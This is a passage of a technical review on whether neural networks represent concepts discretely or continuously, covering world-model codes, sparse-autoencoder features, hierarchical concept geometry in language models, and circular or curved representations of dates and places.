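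The most informative experiment compared two forms of the same quantized code. Quantization picks the nearest vector from a list. If that is the third vector, a world model can receive either the vector itself, which is a series of ordinary numbers, or a one-hot code with a 1 in third place and 0s elsewhere. Both forms carry the same information, and both are discrete because each can take only as many values as there are vectors on the list. But the model predicted far more accurately with the one-hot form. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably comes from the code being sparse and binary, not from its being discrete.

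A plausible reason is that a network can learn a separate response to each one-hot code. Multiplying a one-hot code by a table of weights picks out one row of the table, so two codes can have very different effects even if they stand for similar images. This would be useful when the agent picks up a key, which changes little on the screen but a lot about what can happen next.

The one-hot models round each prediction to a valid code before making the next one, which removes small errors before they can accumulate. If the models with ordinary vectors did not do the same, rounding could also account for part of the difference, in which case discreteness would help after all.

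The researchers also tested a sparse but continuous code, in which each number becomes a "fuzzy" one-hot vector. In one experiment, agents had to keep adapting as the layout of the environment changed. The table shows the average reward per layout in the two environments.

| Code | Crossing a wall | Key and door |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Sparse continuous | 574 | 1,033 |
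| One-hot | 674 | 1,324 |

The sparse continuous code closes about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary continuous code and the discrete code in the first environment. In the second it closes about a third, and the confidence intervals for the two continuous codes overlap. In the world-model experiment, the sparse continuous code had the same trouble with rare events as the ordinary one, so sparsity does not fully explain the discrete code's advantage. More sparsity is also not always better. When the researchers varied it while keeping network size fixed, codes with seven 0s for every 1 worked best.

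Grid worlds are already discrete, since the agent is always in one square or another. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which makes their results weak evidence about scenes with continuous positions.

### Robots, ghosts and roads

Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, worked with simulated robots, whose joints can be at any angle. Their encoder squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1 and rounds it to one of a few evenly spaced values. Each code is a pair of numbers, the first with five possible values and the second with three, so there are 15 possible codes. A state of the world consists of 512 such pairs.

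Agents needed less experience to learn with these discrete codes than with continuous ones, even when both versions used the same squared-error loss. This is better evidence that discreteness itself can help. Performance improved further when the model predicted a probability for each code and sampled from these probabilities during training. Continuous models that predicted a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians did much worse on one of the two sets of tasks, so the ability to represent several outcomes does not seem to be enough.

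But one-hot codes hindered learning here, the opposite of their effect in the grid worlds. When the part of the model that predicts the next state received one-hot codes, the agent failed to learn. When only the other parts received them, the agent did as well as with pairs on every task except one with a humanoid robot, but training was slower. Scannell and colleagues argue that one-hot codes discard order. Among the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the first is closer to the second than to the third, while any two one-hot codes are equally far apart. Order matters for joint angles, whereas the important differences in a grid world may be between having a key and not having one.

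These agents also use values between the codes. When an agent plans its next action, it averages all the possible codes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, instead of picking one. If 0 and 0.5 are equally likely, the model continues from 0.25, which is not a valid code. Scannell and colleagues find that this works well, probably because the codes are ordered, so an average of them is still a meaningful value. The codes therefore behave more like marks on a ruler than like separate categories. The agent only roughly matches TD-MPC2, an earlier agent with continuous latents, although giving TD-MPC2 the new codes improved it.

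Results for video are mixed as well. *Orbis* (2025) compared discrete and continuous codes in a world model for driving. The researchers trained one encoder with a quantization step and then skipped that step half the time, so that it could supply both. *Orbis 2* (2026) summarizes the outcome as favoring continuous codes, which were less brittle and better for predicting far ahead.

Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, point out that quantization also removes visual detail, so the result might not be due to how well each model learned the dynamics. They avoided this problem by using a version of Pac-Man on an 8 × 8 grid. Each cell has seven possible contents, so a block of four cells has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible states, and a discrete code can represent every block exactly. The continuous models predicted colours, and the researchers changed each predicted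 pixel to the nearest valid colour before the next step, so both kinds of model benefited from rounding.

All the models learned the predictable parts of the game almost perfectly and differed mainly in how well they handled three ghosts that moved at random. After only 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations of training, the best categorical model produced 64 steps without breaking a rule in about 86% of its games. Continuous models needed more training and still made more mistakes, such as letting characters disappear.

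However, that categorical model always chose the most likely option, which helps a model obey the rules but makes it poor at imitating ghosts that move randomly. To test how well the models estimated the probability of each move, the researchers sampled predictions and measured their distance from the true probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. One categorical model scored 0.30, the two continuous models scored 0.33 and 0.34, and the other categorical model scored 0.67. Even a perfect model would score somewhat above 0, because each score is based on a limited number of samples. So the categorical code helped the models avoid impossible futures but gave no consistent advantage in estimating how likely the possible ones were.

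Pac-Man's world is as discrete as the grid worlds, but the researchers also built a 3D maze in which the agent moves continuously among bouncing spheres. Categorical models again did better after little training, but the continuous ones had closed much of the gap by the end of training. As with the models of Meyer and colleagues, the discrete code seems to let a model learn with less training, but not to let it do anything it couldn't do with a continuous code.

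Designers have other reasons to choose one code or the other. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) uses strings of bits because they suit planning by search, while *World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends continuous latents for control tasks where intermediate states are meaningful. In all these systems, the designers decided whether the states would be discrete. Their performance is evidence about which codes are useful, but not about which ones a network would learn if it could use either.

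### Striped features in a model of 3D shapes

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports discrete states in a network that could have used continuous ones. The network, Dora-VAE, compresses 3D objects. It turns points from an object's surface into latent vectors, each tied to one of the points and made up of 64 continuous numbers. A decoder then rebuilds the object by using these vectors to compute which locations in space are occupied.

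The researchers encoded 53,000 objects as 4,096 vectors each and trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors. Its dictionary had 512 entries, and about eight were active for each vector. They then coloured each object's points by how active a given entry was.

Most entries responded to position along one axis. A typical entry was active in a stripe across the object and inactive elsewhere, and some were active in several stripes. Miao and colleagues conclude that an entry records whether a point is in a certain region, not how far along the axis it is. They had expected something like three continuous features, one for each axis, because these would be enough to record a position and the points are spread fairly evenly through space.

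They also removed entries gradually. If z is a latent vector, α is the activation of an entry and w is its direction in the dictionary, the altered vector is

z′ = z − tαw

where t rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The researchers did this for 16 entries in each object, 848,000 removals in all, and measured the error in the rebuilt shape. The error typically followed an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a rapid rise, then little change again. The curve was steepest for the entries whose removal did the most damage. In one example, parts of a shape faded out and reappeared elsewhere without sliding across the space between. Replacing one entry with another moved a cobblestone path upwards while preserving its form, so the entries clearly affect where the decoder places things.

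Miao and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the network learns. They write each latent vector as a sum of features eⱼ with strengths αⱼ. If θ stands for the encoder's weights, the product rule gives

∂z/∂θ = Σ (∂αⱼ/∂θ · eⱼ + αⱼ · ∂eⱼ/∂θ)

In the second term, αⱼ multiplies the change in the direction eⱼ, so inputs where a feature is strong have the most influence on what the feature represents. If a feature starts out stronger towards the top of an object, points near the top will shape it most, and the researchers suspect that it gradually comes to represent only that region.

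This is not a convincing reason to expect discrete states. Large discs would also have the most influence on a feature for diameter, but the feature would still represent diameter. The product rule also applies to the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, which learn a continuous circle when their items form a ring.

The limit on information may be a better reason to expect discrete states. Dora-VAE adds noise to its latent vectors, and networks of this type are penalized for the information they store. As we saw with the coder, the best set of reconstructions for a variable spread evenly between two ends is finite. But that result matters mainly when bits are scarce, and Dora-VAE may have plenty because it uses thousands of vectors for each object.

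### Stripes from a continuous code

The sparse autoencoder could also have produced the stripes by itself, an objection the paper doesn't address directly. Suppose a network represents hue as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and an autoencoder has four entries, pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with only one allowed to be active at a time. The entry at 0 degrees will be active for hues within 45 degrees of it, with a strength between 0.71 and 1, and inactive for the rest, so it will look like a switch even though the network represents hue continuously.

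The autoencoder would have less need to do this if position were stored along a straight line, because one or two entries could follow the whole line. Dora-VAE's encoder instead receives a positional encoding, which usually consists of sines and cosines of each coordinate at several frequencies. If x runs from 0 to 1 along an object, cos(8πx) repeats every quarter of the way. An entry that was active only when this value was high would form several stripes because of the input format.

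One of the paper's results fits this objection. The researchers trained groups of autoencoders on different subsets of the data and measured how similar their entries were, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The average similarity was 0.42 with 256 entries, 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. Miao and colleagues suspect this is because entries can tile the range of positions in many ways, as they can with a language model's continuum of temperatures. The autoencoder also fails to reproduce part of each latent vector, and that part could contain finer information about position.

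The S-shaped curves have a different weakness, which is that they may describe the decoder and not the code. The decoder has to say whether each location is occupied, so it may behave like a threshold. Suppose its output for one location is

1 / (1 + e^(−12(s − ½)))

where s = 1 − t is the fraction of the entry that remains. When a quarter of the entry is gone, the squared error is only 0.2% of its final value. It reaches 25% at the halfway point and 91% when three quarters are gone. The curve is S-shaped although s changes smoothly throughout. The discreteness could therefore be in the read-out, as with the voltage that switches on a lamp.

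The sudden reappearance of shapes also doesn't show that there are no states in between. Removing the 0-degree entry from a hue at 0 degrees moves it from (1, 0) to the centre of the circle. This path doesn't pass through the hues at 10 or 20 degrees, so there is no reason to expect them to appear.

Miao and colleagues test whether their autoencoder biases the results, but only for a narrower claim about where the steep part of the curve falls. They find that the damage caused by removing an entry predicts this point better than how active or common the entry is. This does not help decide whether the code behind the stripes is continuous.

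The most direct control would be to shift an object a little at a time, encode it at each position, and follow the latent vector of one surface point without using the sparse autoencoder. The vector should change steadily throughout if the code is continuous, but if the network uses separate states, it should barely move while the point is inside a stripe and change rapidly at the edge. Passing these vectors to the decoder would also show whether the rebuilt shape slides or jumps when every vector comes from a real position.

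As a second control, to test the dictionary, researchers could train the same sparse autoencoder on the positional encodings alone, which are continuous by construction. If its entries form similar stripes, the stripes in Dora-VAE are not evidence of discrete states. Miao and colleagues plan to look for the same patterns in other models, including text and image models, but without controls like these, stripes there would be just as ambiguous.

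## Animal, dog and poodle in language models

Smith asked whether dog and greyhound should have separate entries in a catalogue of a model's features. A language model could have an unrelated feature for each name in a taxonomy, or it could build specific concepts out of general ones. It could also represent only how similar words are to each other, without any levels. To find out, researchers have examined the vectors that models assign to words and the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn from the models' activations.

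### A vector for "animal"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, worked out what the geometry should be if a model can vary each concept separately. They studied only the last step of the computation. By then, the model has turned the text so far into a single vector λ. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y), called its unembedding, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to

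e^(λ·γ(y))

Park and colleagues first "whiten" the space, shifting and stretching it so that the vectors of the whole vocabulary average zero and vary equally in every direction. They change the context vector to compensate, so the probabilities stay the same. Let g(y) be the whitened vector of token y.

If a vector ℓ stands for animal, adding it to the context should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". Otherwise it would partly be a vector for dogs. Adding ℓ multiplies those odds by e^(ℓ·g(dog) − ℓ·g(cat)), so ℓ·g(dog) must equal ℓ·g(cat). The same is true of every pair of animal words. In the ideal case, ℓ·g(y) therefore has one value for all animals and another, which we can set to zero, for everything else.

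This is close to the classical theory of concepts, since it makes a penguin exactly as much a bird as a robin. Park and colleagues expect training to produce only an approximation of such a vector, with the values for animal words scattered around one number, the values for other words scattered around zero, and little overlap between them.

They also give each vector a length, equal to how far the category's words lie along it, so that vectors can be added and subtracted. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish then becomes a polytope, a solid shape with one of the four vectors at each corner. The corners are separate, but the points between them form a continuum, and the definition allows a context vector to lie halfway between bird and mammal.

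The vectors for a general and a specific concept should also have a particular relationship. Adding the animal vector shouldn't change the odds of birds against mammals, so it has to be at right angles to the difference between their vectors. Park and colleagues prove that it is also at right angles to the offset from animal to mammal:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

For example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). The mammal and bird vectors are each the animal vector plus a different offset. The cosine of the angle between them is 4/5, because they share the animal part. A poodle vector would add offsets for dog and poodle to the mammal vector.

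### The WordNet test

To test these predictions, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They took every node with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2B, which gave 593 noun nodes and 364 verb nodes. Each node includes the words of all the nodes below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal word and an animal word.

For each node, the researchers estimated a vector from 70% of the words, looking for a direction along which those words lie close together and far from the rest of the vocabulary. They then checked where the other 30% fell, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for non-members. For most nodes, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell near 0.

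Vectors for nearby WordNet nodes, such as mammal and bird, were similar, and the offset from a parent's vector to its child's was nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. The results for Llama 3 8B were much the same.

The researchers also added vectors to the context and calculated how the odds changed. The table gives the average change in log odds, with the standard deviation across word pairs.

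| Vector added | Change for that contrast | Contrast one level down | Change for the lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory, but the standard deviations show that adding a vector can still change the relative odds of individual words. A change of 1.22 in log odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4, so adding the plant-to-animal vector often makes a particular mammal word considerably more or less likely relative to a particular reptile word. The table is also not an independent test, because the change in log odds depends only on the added vector and the two word vectors, whatever the context, and the researchers used all the words to estimate the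 vectors for this table.

### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears for meaningless categories. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by only about 0.02. Whitening pushes a vocabulary's vectors even closer to right angles.

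Their simplest example is a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where whitening can make all six vectors exactly perpendicular. Call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and let a be the only "lant" among the bleggs. If each letter's vector has length 1 and a category's vector is the average of its members, then

blegg · lant = ⅓ and blegg · blegg = 3 × (⅓)² = ⅓

so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, and the invented hierarchy passes the test. (The original example adds the members' vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but the definition used by Park and colleagues gives the average.)

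Golechha and colleagues also ran the original code on new word lists. The directions for joy and sadness appeared to be at right angles, although one might expect them to be opposite. Five nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", formed a polytope as neat as the one for animals. The animal categories still formed an equally neat polytope when random numbers replaced the trained unembeddings. A few random points in 2,048 dimensions are practically certain to be the corners of a polytope, so the polytopes are not surprising.

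In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the objection, one of the original paper's authors pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness didn't include an estimated vector for joy. With one, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy is 0.68, far from a right angle. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length each make a 45-degree angle with their difference, for a cosine of 0.71. Unrelated concepts therefore fail the test of parent and offset, even though their vectors are nearly perpendicular. A revised version of the paper confirms this by replacing each parent with a random node, which moves the cosine far from zero.

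The revision also adds a control with shuffled vectors and the same word lists. The right angles remained after shuffling because, as with the bleggs, all of the child's words are also the parent's words. To break this link, Park and colleagues then estimated each node from its own random 70% of the words. The cosine stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

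We can check that figure with simple averages. If all word vectors are perpendicular, the independent samples should give a cosine of about −0.24 when a child has half of its parent's words, and −0.19 when it has a third. The real vectors presumably avoid this drop because animal words resemble each other, so different samples of them have similar averages.

The critics seem correct about the polytopes and about the first version of the paper lacking the controls it needed. Park and colleagues also find that the right angles disappear without whitening. The better evidence is that held-out words fall where the theory predicts and that sibling categories have similar vectors, because shuffling removes both effects. These results show that animal words share a component, but not that the model has a separate node for animal.

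### Levels from word counts

The shared component may come from how often words occur together. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that two words tend to appear near each other more often when fewer links separate them in WordNet. They measured how far co-occurrence exceeds what the words' frequencies alone would produce, and fitted the curve

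f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of links. This gives 0.57 for "tree" and "plant", which are one link apart, and 0.17 for "tree" and "organism", which are two apart.

The coordinates of older word embeddings such as word2vec come from the strongest modes of the table of co-occurrences, which resemble the modes in the networks of Saxe and colleagues. Nava and Wyart prove that if f is positive and falls with distance on a regular tree, the modes separate the branches in the same order, from the broadest to the narrowest. For a tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom, the fitted curve gives a strength of 2.7 to the contrast between plants and animals and 1.8 to the contrast between birds and fish.

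The same pattern appears in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Nava and Wyart conclude that graded similarities between pairs of words are enough to produce the geometry, without any mechanism specific to hierarchies. Finding a tree in the geometry is therefore weak evidence that the model stores a tree.

Unembeddings also cover only single tokens at the model's last step. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in the intermediate layers of four models, using names of people, places, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level, they fitted a linear map between the activations for a child, such as Osaka, and those for its parent, Japan. They then tested the map on other branches of the tree, for example by training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania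 and testing on places in Asia and Africa. They included only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the correct parent for 93% of organizations, 72% of organisms and 52% of research topics. When the researchers subtracted the vector for the original parent and added the vector for another, the model's preferred parent changed in 57% of cases for organizations and organisms, and 35% for research topics. They could make the model call Hank Aaron a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but couldn't make it call LeBron James a tennis player.

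Some of the errors would be impossible in a strict tree. The map for one level correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, but the map for the next level placed them among the fish. The maps also put the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. These errors may come from the maps rather than the model, because the researchers fitted a separate map for each level. But the model evidently contains enough information to place something correctly at one level without guaranteeing a correct placement at the next.

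### How "dog" absorbs "animal"

If the vector for dog is the vector for animal plus an offset, a good dictionary could have one entry for animal and another for the offset, with both active whenever the text is about a dog. Park and colleagues recommend this because entries for whole concepts such as animal, mammal and bird would point in similar directions and be hard to separate. A sparse autoencoder may learn a different dictionary, because its training penalizes active entries.

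*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) defines two ways in which a dictionary can depart from the expected hierarchy. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a smaller dictionary's broad entry with several specific ones, which together cover the same inputs with little overlap. For example, an entry for animals might split into entries for mammals, birds and fish. In feature absorption, the general entry remains but does not activate for some of the inputs it should cover, because a more specific entry activates instead.

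A small example shows why absorption can lower the training loss. Let a and d be perpendicular unit vectors. A text about a cat produces the activation vector a, and a text about a dog produces a + d. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors perfectly.

| Dictionary | First entry | Second entry | Activations for a cat | Activations for a dog | Total for a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
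| Separate | a | d | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | a | (a + d)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The sparsity penalty is λ times the total activation. It is λ for a cat in both dictionaries, but for a dog it is 2λ in the first and only 1.41λ in the second. Training therefore favours the second, in which the dog entry also carries "animal" and the animal entry stays off for dogs. Adding another perpendicular direction for poodle makes the saving larger, because the total activation is 3 with three separate entries and √3 (about 1.73) with a single poodle entry. Training similarly favours absorption in autoencoders that limit the number of active entries, because absorption frees an entry for something else.

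Someone who looked at the cats, horses and birds that activate the first entry would label it "animal", but the label would fail for dogs. The model's activation vector for a dog still contains all of a, and a linear probe for animals would find it.

Absorption can also make a yes-or-no concept look graded. Suppose some animals, such as wolves, are doglike to a degree s between 0 and 1, and produce the vector a + sd. The absorbed dictionary rebuilds this vector with an activation of 1 − s for its animal entry and 1.41s for its dog entry. The animal activation falls as the animals become more doglike, although all of them are equally animals.

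*A is for Absorption* (Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measures both effects in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. It uses the first letters of words, for which the right answer is always known. "Lion" belongs to the words that begin with L just as dogs belong to the animals, so an entry for "lion" could absorb the letter.

To detect splitting, they fitted probes that could use only k entries of the dictionary and checked whether performance jumped when k increased by one. Using two entries instead of one greatly improved performance for L, which suggests that the letter had split, but made little difference for N. Both splitting and absorption were more common in sparser autoencoders, and absorption was also more common in those with larger dictionaries. This fits the example above, where sparsity favors absorption and a larger dictionary provides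 the specific entries. It also weakens the hope that a large enough dictionary will be a complete catalogue, because adding specific entries can make the general ones less reliable.

### Nested dictionaries

A true list of a model's concepts should be complete, and its items shouldn't break down into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested both requirements in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They "stitched" autoencoders by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, and found that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first, and found that entries in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of entries from a smaller one.

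The absorbed dog entry would decompose this way, into a and d. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, while the larger one contains compounds. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for another method or choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. The second option resembles how people choose between "animal" and "dog" in conversation.

Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a design that keeps several levels at once. It trains dictionaries of increasing size inside each other, like Russian dolls. If m is one of the chosen sizes, the first m entries have to rebuild the input without help from the rest. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the reconstruction as

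x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ = D₁…ₘ z₁…ₘ + b

where D₁…ₘ contains the first m entries, z₁…ₘ their activations, and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the error at every size, which should push general concepts into the early entries.

In the example with cats and dogs, suppose the animal entry comes first and must reconstruct the input alone. With the separate dictionary, it leaves out d for each dog, which gives a squared error of 1. With the absorbed dictionary, it is inactive for dogs, so the squared error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

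The first entry may still not be a pure animal direction. If dogs made up half of the animals and one entry were used to rebuild them all as accurately as possible, its best direction would lean 32 degrees from a towards d, compared with only 6 degrees if dogs made up a tenth. The direction that counts as the general concept therefore depends partly on which animals are common in the training data.

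*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these autoencoders tend to be best or nearly best at tasks such as detecting a concept from a few entries and removing a chosen concept. Their performance also holds steady or improves as the dictionary grows. The nesting reduces absorption, but it doesn't guarantee that the same useful entries will recur in different training runs or at different levels of sparsity.

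The levels of a Matryoshka dictionary are also weak evidence of levels in the model. The designers fix the nested sizes in advance or draw them at random during training. An autoencoder trained this way on evenly spread hues would probably learn broad arcs first and narrower ones later, although the circle of hues has no levels.

### Grammar as a more discrete case

An English speaker has to choose between "is" and "are", but two nouns can be similar in meaning to any degree. Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that language models encode much of grammar in a nearly discrete way but represent word meanings more continuously. Networks can do both because their nonlinear functions, like the S-shaped score for red, can act gradually or almost like a switch.

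Some of Boleda's evidence concerns single neurons. In a translation network from before transformers, changing one neuron's activation for the word "supported" switched the French translation from past to present tense. Changing another neuron switched a Spanish translation from feminine to masculine. In the language model BERT, one attention head links possessives such as "its" to the noun they belong to, even with several words in between.

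The largest example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress that name, and a third group copies the remaining name, "Mary". These steps resemble an algorithm that a programmer might write.

Boleda calls behaviour near-discrete if a small part of the network has a causal role in encoding or processing a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. This definition is about where the information is, not whether its values are separate, so a single neuron that encoded temperature would satisfy it even if its activation could take any value. To test for discreteness in the sense used here, researchers could move the tense neuron gradually from its past value to its present value and check whether later layers change gradually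 or jump. The translation can't distinguish these cases, because its words are separate and it has to switch at some point in either case.

The parts are not perfectly separate either. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads partly took over. An analysis of GPT-2 small found that about 90% of its attention heads have several unrelated functions. Boleda takes the remaining 10% as evidence that networks sometimes learn specialized parts even when they don't have to. Boleda also acknowledges that the definition of near-discreteness is fuzzy.

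Grammar has unclear cases too. "A group of students" can take either "is" or "are", depending partly on meaning. But most sentences require one form or the other, so keeping singular and plural well apart is more useful to a network than doing the same for "fast" and "swift".

### Human boundaries and typicality

Even if a model's categories are graded, they may not be graded the way human ones are. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared the word embeddings of language models with data from classic experiments on how people categorize. The models' broad categories agreed well with people's, but their embeddings captured finer distinctions poorly, including which members people consider typical. A model can thus group robins and penguins with other birds without reproducing the human judgement that a robin is the better example.

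The comparison also measures how categories trade compression against accuracy. By these measures, the models' categories are more compact than human ones, which keep more detail than an efficient code for the same embeddings would. But people use categories to predict, explain and act, and the distance between embeddings may not reflect how serious an error is in those tasks, so the result doesn't show that human categories are inefficient. Shani and colleagues call their measures a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

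The weak match on typicality could also come from the embeddings. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, while people's judgements can depend on context, as in Labov's experiment with cups and bowls. Activations from later layers, recorded while a model processes a sentence about birds, would allow a fairer comparison.

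## Years, places and days of the week in language models

Animal, dog and poodle are separate words, so a model could represent each with a separate state. Time, place and temperature vary continuously, although texts describe them with separate words and numbers, so they are a more direct test of whether a large language model can have an abstract concept with continuous values.

### A concept as a space

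*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines a concept as a topological space that people can attach a real-world meaning to. A topological space is a set of values with a notion of which ones are near each other. The space is two points for a yes-or-no concept, a line for time, and a plane or a sphere for location.

A network represents the concept if it assigns a different vector φ(z) to each value z. If φ is also continuous, the vectors form a representation manifold. An interval of time becomes a curve, a circle of hues becomes a loop, and a rectangular map becomes a sheet. Each of these shapes can bend through many more dimensions than the concept has.

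The activation for a particular text also contains other information. Modell assumes that it simply adds up:

x = φ(z) + η

where η stands for everything in the text apart from the concept. Two songs from 1969 have the same φ(z) but different titles and singers, and so a different η. In the terms used for the coloured discs, φ drops every variable except the year, which it can keep at full resolution.

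### Songs and places in Llama 2

Unlike an ordinary linear probe, whose target is fixed in advance, Modell's Manifold Probe chooses the target as well. It searches for a function f of the year and a direction w that together minimize

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

plus penalties for large weights and for sharp bends in f. The values of f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. The probe then looks for a second function that is uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. These functions are the features of the year that a linear read-out can recover. A further regression finds the direction uₖ that goes with each one, which gives the curve:

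φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + f₃(z)u₃ + …

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b with two existing datasets, one of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and the other of 17,381 places in the United States. The model received each name, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", as input, and the probe used the activations at the last token. The probe was fitted on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

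The best feature of time was almost the same as the year, but several more complicated functions of the year were also predictable. For places, the best feature was easier to predict than latitude or longitude.

Any rotation of these features describes the same curve, so Modell chose one that made each feature close to zero for most inputs. After rotation, many of the 32 place features were each concentrated on a single state, and the five time features roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The same manifold therefore supports both a continuous value (the year or location) and a set of categories (the decade or state).

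The separation is only rough. On test works, linear predictions of the rotated time features had an R² between 0.34 and 0.44. Some of the error may come from songs whose dates the model hasn't learned. The rotation is also designed to produce features with a single bump, which it could do on any smooth curve, and five features can't match seven decades one to one. The model may represent decades no differently from other ten-year spans, such as 1965 to 1974. The states are better evidence of categories, because bumps that were spread over a map just to cover it would not be expected to line up with Ohio or Texas.

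To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell took 1,400 works from the test set and added 100φ(z) to the activation at the end of each title, for every target year z and every layer. The model then had to complete a sentence about the release date. The change partly succeeded in moving its answers towards the target year, and worked best at layers 8 and 14 of 32. It had no effect from layer 20 onwards, presumably because the model had already copied the date to later tokens. The model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

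This is good evidence that the model uses the directions in which the curve points. It is weaker evidence about the curve's exact shape, because the method adds a new year without removing the old one, and the sum may not lie on the curve.

### How bending a line makes room for categories

If a model stored the year as a position z along a straight line, any linear read-out would have the form wz + b, which rises or falls steadily with z. A threshold on that read-out could pick out the years after 1970 or the years before 1980, but not the 1970s alone.

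Bending the line removes the problem. Let z be the number of decades since the start of 1950, so that the 1970s run from 2 to 3, and let the model represent each date by the point (z, z²). The read-out

5z − z²

is above 6 only when z is between 2 and 3. For any other stretch from a to b, the read-out (a + b)z − z² is above ab only inside that stretch. The first coordinate still gives the exact date. The categories come from adding thresholds to a code that has no gaps in it.

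*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a general reason for curvature. The next layer of a network receives linear combinations of the activations, so it can easily compute more functions of the year if the curve extends through more dimensions. For example, if z is the year and the curve has coordinates for z, z², z³ and so on, a linear read-out can compute any polynomial in z up to the highest power.

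A circle works the same way. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. A read-out that points at Wednesday gives 1 for Wednesday and cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday. A threshold of 0.8 therefore isolates Wednesday, and the same method works for every other day.

The gap between 1 and 0.62 leaves some room for noise, but it shrinks quickly as the number of values grows. Neighbouring months score 0.87, and neighbouring dates in a 365-day year score 0.9998. Extra dimensions can widen the gap again. If θ is the angle of a day, we can add the coordinates cos 2θ and sin 2θ, then cos 3θ and sin 3θ, and rescale the result to length 1.

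| Dimensions | The day itself | One day away | Two days away | Three days away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.56 | −0.14 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

With six dimensions, each day is easy to isolate but equally far from all the others. The seven points have the same geometry as a one-hot code, which discards the order of the days. A continuous curve still passes through them from Monday to Sunday, but nobody could identify it from the seven points alone. To find out whether such a code is continuous, researchers need inputs that fall between the days.

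### Days around a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind without looking for them specifically. They used new or existing sparse autoencoders for Mistral 7B and GPT-2, grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, and examined what each group reconstructs. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months did in another's. GPT-2 also had a group that showed this pattern for the years of the twentieth century.

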